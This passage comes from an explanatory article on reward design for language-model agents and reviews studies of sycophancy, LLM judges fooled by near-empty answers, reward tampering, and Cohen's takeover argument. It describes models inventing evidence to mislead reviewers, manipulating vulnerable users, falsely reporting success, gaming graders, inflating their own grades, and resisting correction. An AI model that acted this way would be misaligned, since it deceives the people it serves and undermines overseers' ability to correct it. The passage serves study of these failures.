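| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

On the reading task with the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test reviewers wrote, although training had never used those tests. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests.

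A further experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. However, the conditions favoured persuasion. Reviewers had three minutes to judge answers about passages averaging about 5,000 word fragments, far too long to read carefully in that time, so they had to rely on the model's argument. People with more time, or with tools to check quotations, might do considerably better.

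The programming result also shows that training with a formal grader can teach an agent to mislead people. This happened because the program that gave the reward ran two tests and missed the same kinds of errors as people did.

### Training on users' ratings

A paid reviewer and the agent usually know nothing about each other, whereas users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

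For ethical and practical reasons, they used language models to simulate users. Their four settings were conversations about personal problems, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. They started with a model that had ordinary safety training, then repeatedly collected ratings and trained the model on them. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

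At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then changed the personal-problems setting so that only 2% of users rewarded it, and gave those users a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave sensible advice to the other 98%.

The mathematics explains why a small minority is enough. If the agent can tell the groups apart, its average reward is

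$$J = 0.98\,J_{\text{most}} + 0.02\,J_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

and it can raise each part separately. Flattering the 2% costs nothing with everyone else. The small share slows learning, since those users appear in few episodes, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. If the agent couldn't tell them apart, the 98% who dislike bad advice would outvote them.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success, but the agent then learned to get good ratings by talking users out of booking, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination.

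Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tend to be easier to please than real people, which limits what one can conclude about how often this would happen. The result about minorities depends less on how realistic the simulated users are, because it requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and reveal who they are in conversation.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore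 the previous version.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Even a modest change can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.7 from the main reward and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.67, and training starts to favor flattery.

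OpenAI changed several things about GPT-4o at once, including how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and hasn't shown how much the ratings contributed on their own. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a user rated an answer before experiencing its consequences.

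Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. A trial that counts users' approval can't detect a model that has learned to win approval too easily, because the trial has the same weakness as the reward.

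OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to experienced testers. It also promised to hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trial results are good.

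## How are human judgement and automatic checks combined?

A doctor can usually tell good medical advice from bad, but has no time to read the millions of answers a model writes during training. No program can test advice the way a SAT checker tests a formula. Developers therefore ask people to write down in advance what a good answer contains, and a program or another AI model compares each new answer with that description.

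| What a person supplies | What grades each answer | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A program that runs them | The code fails on inputs that nobody tested |
| A reference answer | A language model that compares the two answers | The model accepts an answer that doesn't match |
| A *rubric*, or list of yes-or-no items | A language model that checks the items | The items or their weights favour a bad answer |
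| General instructions | A language model that gives a mark | The mark reflects the model's own habits |

A language model in this role is called an *AI judge*. During training it is part of the agent's environment, as is a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to extend verifiable rewards to subjects such as medicine, economics and psychology. They found that simple rules could check answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data and 45.4% of the questions from a wider range of subjects. The other answers were phrases or explanations, which people can word in many ways.

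For the wider range of subjects, Su and colleagues took 638,000 multiple-choice exam questions and deleted the wrong options, leaving the correct one as the reference answer. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the agent's response, and writes 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. They also tried a *soft* reward, the probability the judge gives to writing 1. If that probability is 0.3 for one response and 0.01 for another, the judge would probably write 0 for both, but the soft reward is still higher for the first.

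Different judges mostly agree when they are given a reference answer. Su and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5-72B using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the other subjects. To get a judge that needs less compute, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of Qwen2.5-72B's judgements. The responses in this data came from an agent that was still in training, so the small judge learned from the kind of messy output it would later grade.

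The agent, also a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 43.4% on the mathematics test before training. Training with a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer raised this to 57.2%, and training with the large judge, Qwen2.5-72B, instead raised it to 62.7%. Qwen2.5-72B itself scored 47.4%. However, it also marked the test, so an agent that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well too. These figures would be more convincing with a different marker.

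Researchers still use this design. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small models to answer questions by searching documents. At the end, each team received a reward of 1 if a language model classified its answer as matching the reference, and 0 otherwise.

### A rubric reward, worked through

A single reference answer is a crude guide when a good response has several parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, split the judgement into a separate list of items for each question. Item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

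$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric with one item, "the final answer equals the stored one", gives the ordinary verifiable reward.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so doctors should start with about 150.

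Suppose that answer A calculates 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it within four hours, and adds a warning about correcting too quickly. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the calculation. Using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each type of item, the two answers score as follows:

| Item | Type | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
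| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood test | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **5.3** | **2.9/5.3 ≈ 0.55** | **2.6/5.3 ≈ 0.49** |

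Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and still gets the higher reward. If the agent's attempts included only answers like these two, training would make A more likely. An answer that satisfied every item would score 1, more than either, so the problem matters most while the agent rarely writes such an answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. A dangerous dose can then outweigh everything else, but nobody can see exactly how much each item counted. This version did better overall than fixed weights, which they describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

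Language models used reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, far more than experts could be asked to write. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, made 16 attempts at each question. GPT-4o-mini judged the attempts, and the agent learned with GRPO.

A smaller experiment compared sources of judgement. The agents trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and the researchers tested them on 1,000 others:

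| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounted for most of the improvement. Rubrics added a few more points, and rubrics written by doctors did about as well as rubrics a model wrote from a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the plain reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. In another test, removing the labels that mark some rubric items as more important didn't hurt the score, but keeping only the essential items lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%.

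GPT-4o-mini marked both the training answers and the HealthBench test answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to match how that model marks. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence because each question has a fixed correct answer. Compared with training on marks a judge gave without a rubric, the best rubric method had a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

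Later researchers have combined rubrics with exact checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group found that verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either alone. Another group added rubric items that penalise faulty steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) brings subject experts back into the process and applies rubrics to agents.

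### Judges that reward empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a serious weakness in a language model used as a judge, which they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The agent's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and many were just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them as correct even though it had the reference answer.

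The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses, including a colon and a single blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a mistake:

| Judge | Average share accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
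| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An agent would learn this trick because it can raise its reward. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 90.5% of the time. An agent that solved 60% of such problems could raise its average reward by about half by answering "Solution" to all of them instead.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to Su and colleagues' 160,000 examples and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the combined set. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses, so the new judge had not memorised those responses. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers had a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' judge, so it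 had not become safer just by rejecting more answers.

All three 7-billion-parameter judges started from the same model, so the table shows the effect of each set of examples separately. Su and colleagues' examples lowered the average error from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the new fragments lowered it to 0.1%.

Other remedies were less reliable. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote of five judgements reduced the large Qwen judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the large judge only the response and the reference, without the question, cut its error on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. Its error on general questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to understand the answers.

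These measurements all use responses the researchers chose in advance. An agent in training may find others that work, just as new adversaries beat KataGo after each defence.

### Training the grader and the tasks as well

Developers can keep training a judge alongside the agent instead of repairing the judge after it fails. Wang and colleagues do this in *RLAnything*, which also rewrites tasks that have become too easy or too hard.

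Take an agent that searches a simulated house for an object. At the end, a program checks whether it succeeded and returns an outcome $O$ of 1 or −1. For each step along the way, a grader model gives three separate votes $S_1, S_2, S_3$, each 1 for a useful step or −1 for a useless or mistaken one. The agent's reward for the step is

$$R = O + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_1 + S_2 + S_3)$$

and the grader's reward for vote $j$ is $R \times S_j$. Suppose two votes are 1 and one is −1. If the episode succeeds, $R = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.33$, so the two favourable votes earn 1.33 and the other earns −1.33. If the episode fails, $R \approx -0.67$, and now the unfavourable vote earns 0.67 while the other two lose as much.

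When the votes are split, their average is always smaller than the outcome, so the grader learns to agree with the program's final check. When all three votes agree, they earn the same reward, so the grader learns nothing from that step. Giving the votes four times as much weight in the grader's reward would let a two-to-one majority override the outcome. In an experiment with that setting, the grader's accuracy in judging single steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but it got worse at predicting final outcomes.

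Wang and colleagues added the learned parts one at a time. They tested agents on household tasks and on desktop computer tasks, including some of kinds that the agents hadn't trained on:

| What changes during training | Household tasks | New household tasks | Desktop tasks | New desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 44.9% | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Agent | 51.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 19.8% |
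| Agent and grader | 55.6% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Agent, grader and tasks | 60.2% | 63.6% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Training the agent brought the largest gain in every column. Training the grader and adapting the tasks helped further, but only a little on new desktop tasks.

In a further test, an agent trained only on the trained grader's votes did better than one trained only on the final checks, which were human-written scripts. Wang and colleagues see this as a way to train on computer tasks without writing a script for each. But the grader had itself learned from the scripts' results, so its votes still depended indirectly on human judgement. Rewriting the desktop tasks also took manual work, because a new goal needs a new script. The researchers prepared variants of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance.

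A rewritten task may also be impossible, but the system's check on success rates seems to catch most of these. When a stronger model tried the accepted tasks 16 times each, it solved between 94% and 97% of them at least once. The rest may be very hard or contain mistakes.

A learned environment still fits the general definition, but its probabilities $\mu$ change during training. As in self-play, the system has to hold them fixed while it computes each update, and the average reward no longer measures progress. The reward can rise because the grader has become more lenient, or stay level because the tasks get harder as fast as the agent improves. The developers therefore need tests that stay the same throughout training and a source of correction outside the loop. In *RLAnything*, the final check provides that correction. If the grader learned only from its own votes, it could learn to reward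 a mistake that the agent then learns to repeat.

### Rewards from what happens afterwards

Rubrics and reference answers are limited in the same way as human reviewers, because someone decides what a good answer is before anyone has tried it. If a better treatment than 150 mEq existed, the rubric in the medical example would penalise an agent for recommending it.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on "human prejudgement", where a person judges an action without seeing its effects, limits what agents can learn. They want agents to learn from *grounded rewards*, which measure those effects. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake can say whether it tastes good. The eater's rating is grounded, even though it comes from a person, because it is based on the result of following the recipe.

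Their evidence comes mostly from formal tasks. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof system. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof system can check a proof exactly and immediately, whereas it might take months to see whether a health agent's advice helped, and many other things would have affected the patient in the meantime.

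Grounded signals are plentiful, and Silver and Sutton list dozens, from exam results to energy consumption. No single one matches everything a user might want, so they propose a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A very simple version would be

$$r = w_1 \times \text{sleep} + w_2 \times \text{steps} + w_3 \times \text{change in heart rate}$$

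The agent learns to increase $r$, possibly through thousands of small decisions. Occasionally the user says how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the weights. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. They hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning and correct the reward when it is wrong.

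### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe goals, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that future agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but disagrees that the proposal would make them do what users want.

He first argues that an agent could maximise each individual signal in ways the user would not want. If the reward depends on steps from a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on real exercise, a powerful enough agent could force the user to exercise. An agent trying to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

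Byrnes argues that the second level of learning doesn't help because it only chooses among these rewards. He imagines a system that sets 100 weights on 100 measurements. If every setting in this "100-dimensional snake pit" leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that one could instead treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes answers that the agent could then force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

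Developers normally deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and to be profitable. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, because an agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to hide that goal. He also considers rewarding only short-term results. This would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

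Silver had partly anticipated the objection on a podcast. He said that a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being will detect when its actions start to distress people and change its behavior. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent can also reduce signs of distress by suppressing or altering them. One reader of the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable agents. Byrnes doubts that this will force a general solution, since developers can keep fixing the faults they notice.

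Which side is right depends on whether the user can still correct the reward after something goes wrong. If the agent puts the tracker on a paint shaker and the user sees this, the user can complain, the weight on steps falls to zero, and the two-level system has worked as intended. An agent that can only send text messages may never be able to do much worse. Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents that can keep the user from finding out or from changing the weights, and nothing in Silver and Sutton's sketch would prevent an agent from doing so. Even with weaker agents, the top level depends on users' reported satisfaction, which is much like the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

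## Is training on formal tasks safer than training on human feedback?

Byrnes objected that a capable agent could get high rewards by deceiving or overpowering the people who supply them. Training on formal tasks doesn't reward persuasion, because nobody can flatter or threaten a SAT checker. But the agent may be able to reach the computer that stores the checker's code and records, and training with a checker doesn't teach the agent anything about what people want.

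### The case for formal tasks

The learning rule reinforces actions that raise the reward, whatever the reason for the increase. Predicting what training will reinforce therefore requires tracing the *path from action to reward*, the chain of events through which an action affects the reward. When a person grades an answer, this path includes what the person notices and believes, so an answer can get a higher rating by sounding right as well as by being right. When a SAT checker grades an answer, the path runs from the submitted values, through the evaluation of the clauses, to a reward of 1 or 0.

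Suppose an agent can answer a request for advice in two ways:

| Answer | Quality | Readers' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Let the agent flatter with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The slope of its average reward is then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{honest}})$$

The difference in brackets is +0.1 if the reward is approval, so training makes flattery more likely. It is −0.2 if the reward is an exact measure of quality, so training makes flattery less likely. With a step size of 1, training on approval takes about 130 average updates to raise the probability of flattery from 50% to 90%, while training on quality takes about 66 to lower it from 50% to 10%.

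During those 130 updates, average approval rises from 0.75 to 0.79 while average quality falls from 0.60 to 0.52. A developer who measures only approval sees steady progress. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that real reviewers' approval rose while correctness barely changed.

Readers' errors, like a simulator's, matter only if they change which answer scores higher. If readers had given the flattering answer 0.65, they would still have overrated it, but training on their ratings would have favoured the honest answer.

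The example also assumes an exact measure of quality, which does not exist for most advice. If a developer switches from advice to SAT problems, the agent has no incentive to flatter, but that is partly because flattery has no role in solving SAT problems.

### Gaming a reward function and tampering with it

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *gaming* a reward function from *tampering* with the process that computes the reward. An agent that games a reward function gets a high score by exploiting the grader's rule without changing the grader, for example by writing a program that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fails on all others. An agent that tampers changes the grader's code, the feedback that trains the grader, or the information the grader receives.

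One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Rats did something similar in the 1950s. Researchers connected a button to an electrode in their brains, and the rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Everitt and colleagues work through a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at each step is

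$$R_t = \theta_{\text{d}} \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta_{\text{r}} \times \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

The two settings $\theta_{\text{d}}$ and $\theta_{\text{r}}$ are also squares on the grid, and stepping on one switches it between −1 and +1. They start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, so the agent has these options:

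| What the agent does | $\theta_{\text{d}}$ | $\theta_{\text{r}}$ | Goal area | Reward per step | What the user would have given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the settings | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Switches $\theta_{\text{d}}$ itself | +1 | +1 | All three | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will choose the last option, even though the reward function is an exact formula and there is no human judgement to mislead. An exact reward function therefore does not protect against tampering.

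Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. In the grid world, the agent's action can affect the reward through the diamonds and rocks, as the user intends, or through the settings. If a diagram has no path from the action through the settings to the reward, the agent has no incentive to change the settings. If there is such a path, the agent may have an incentive, depending on the numbers.

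The same analysis applies to a SAT task. An agent that can submit only true-or-false values cannot affect the checker's code, but one that can run commands on the machine that stores the results could also get reward by changing them. The earlier example could include a third option, in which the agent edits the file that records the exact measure of quality. The advice would then be worth 0, but its recorded score would be 1. Once the agent has tried this, training on the "exact" measure will favour it over the honest answer, which scores 0.7.

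Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. Someone who saw only the grid's rules would call the last option the best solution to a puzzle. It counts as tampering because the user treats two of the squares as a reward function and assumes the agent will leave them alone. Designers who want to rule out tampering therefore have to state which parts of the environment the agent must not touch.

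Designers can also give an agent less reason to tamper, for example by having it predict the results of its plans and score them with its current reward function, so that changing the function later gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent's behavior depends on whether its planning accounts for future changes to its reward function. If the agent foresees that a corrected function will change its later actions, it protects the current one by avoiding the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though it would keep its present goal, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It accepts the correction when it comes and ends up gathering diamonds.

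Another design, which assistance games also use, treats the user's feedback as evidence about an unknown goal. In the grid world, this agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Its only reason to influence the user is to get better information. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could get information by forcefully interrogating someone. The designers must also specify how the user's feedback relates to their goals, and the agent may ignore a valid correction if the designers get this wrong.

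These results hold for agents of any ability under certain assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. But both designs need an agent that scores predicted futures with an explicit goal, and a language model trained with a policy gradient has no obvious place for such a goal.

### When the world and the signal predict the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would probably tamper with their rewards even if the grader were perfect. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

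Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has observed. The *distal* one is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* one is that it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both give every past reward the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{box} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{camera} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{box})}{P(\text{camera})}$$

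More data of the same kind will never distinguish between the hypotheses. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, because the reward depends on what the camera sees, and this would rule out the hypothesis the designers wanted the agent to learn.

Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how long the agent expects to keep earning rewards. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and thinks there is a 10% chance that it could earn 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees. Testing this means giving up one step's reward. With 1,000 steps to go, the expected gain is $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 999 \approx 40$, compared with the 0.6 it gives up. With five steps to go, the expected gain is only 0.16, so the test isn't worth running.

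An agent that had learned the camera hypothesis would try to control the camera's input for as long as possible. Showing the camera a card would achieve little if the operators then switched the agent off. Cohen argues that the agent's best plan is to take over the world and guard the camera against every threat. It would use more resources even to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of losing its reward to one in ten million. In The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

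The argument has six assumptions, and each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | The task is narrow enough to do well without working out where rewards come from |
| It plans rationally and tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost | Designers make it pessimistic about actions whose results it doesn't know |
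| It doesn't start out almost certain that the camera hypothesis is false | Its task involves a simple world with no cameras or computers in it |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It has few actions, or only the next few rewards matter to it |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it | Operators seal the agent off so well that such an argument exists |
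| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win | People keep the ability to stop it |

Telling the agent that some rewards don't count may not help. Cohen considers a button that operators press whenever a card is in front of the camera, to mark the reward as false. The agent can then hypothesize that its reward is whatever the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, but it still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether many such corrections could make the camera hypothesis too complicated for an agent to give it much weight.

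The box is never wrong, so the argument applies to formal graders as much as to human ones. A proof checker also sends its result down a wire. But Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for an agent that only plays chess. The hypothesis that winning brings a reward is far simpler than one that describes Earth, a computer, and a memory cell recording the result. An agent that can only make chess moves could hardly test the second hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected gain from testing it in the example above falls to 0.0000004.

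This supports training on formal tasks, but it depends on the agent having a simple picture of the world and few ways to act, and an exact grader does not ensure either. A language model that trains on SAT problems has already learned about computers, files and test scripts from its training text. The hypothesis that a program somewhere records its score therefore adds little complexity to what it already knows, even if every problem it sees is pure logic.

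The last two assumptions change the predicted outcome from a nuisance to a catastrophe, and current systems provide little direct evidence on them. The argument is also weaker under Christiano's definition in Arbital, which assumes that a learner maximises the reward in each episode separately. Such a learner gains nothing from guarding a camera after the episode ends, so a long-lasting takeover would increase its reward only if the episode were very long.

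### Does an agent come to want reward?

Cohen's argument seems to assume that training produces an agent that pursues reward, a premise the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. Turner argued in 2022 that policy gradient methods don't generally produce agents like this.

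In these methods, the reward scales the update. A language model that answers one question per episode doesn't observe its reward, which goes to the program that adjusts the weights after the answer is finished. Turner's example is an agent that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which was probably about rubbish and bins. If the agent later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the agent to care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

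Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high rewards and must therefore produce agents that want them. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If all the rubbish were in a blue room, training would also select for reaching blue rooms. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want other things.

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent might play a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. In its first attempts at a game, it has to form ideas about what earns points, test them, and then act on the best one. Whatever its deeper motive, it is deliberately optimising reward, and if it finds this strategy useful in games, it may use it elsewhere. The reply is strongest for agents that observe their rewards and learn from them while they act. Turner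 limited his claim to simpler methods. In 2025 he added that training on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that the rewards might then strengthen those thoughts.

Researchers have since tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

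$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\lnot f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\lnot f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$ rather than its opposite. $G_f$ means the copy has read that graders reward $f$, and $D_{\lnot f}$ means it has read that the developer prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour. A model that followed its developer's preferences over the graders' would have a negative gap.

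Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the articles set other authorities against each other, such as the user against the developer, the gaps stayed small. On two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had read about graders than the early version's did. In one of these tests, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

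To check the method, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to hack rewards. Its gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched its makers' impression of how thoroughly it had learned to hack.

These results do not refute Turner's claim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they leave open whether it values reward for itself or as a means to something else. But the results make his claim less reassuring, because such a model may behave well only while it expects to be graded. The run also focused on capabilities, so a developer can't assume that reward-seeking comes from training on human approval.

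An agent can tamper with its reward without wanting reward. If its output includes the grade that sets the reward, writing a high grade is an action that earns a high reward. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting let two small models grade their own work on three tasks. When those grades set the rewards, the models inflated them substantially without matching gains in accuracy.

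### Better supervision, or no people at all

Some proposals for safer training are meant to make human judgement a better reward, and one is meant to keep people out of the agent's training entirely.

The *reward engineering problem*, as Christiano calls it, is how to score an agent's behaviour so that the highest-scoring strategy is also good behaviour. He simplifies the problem by assuming that the evaluator is smarter than the agent and has plenty of time. Direct supervision can still fail. Suppose someone asks for an original picture and the agent copies an existing one with small changes. The agent had to look at only one picture, but the evaluator may have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying.

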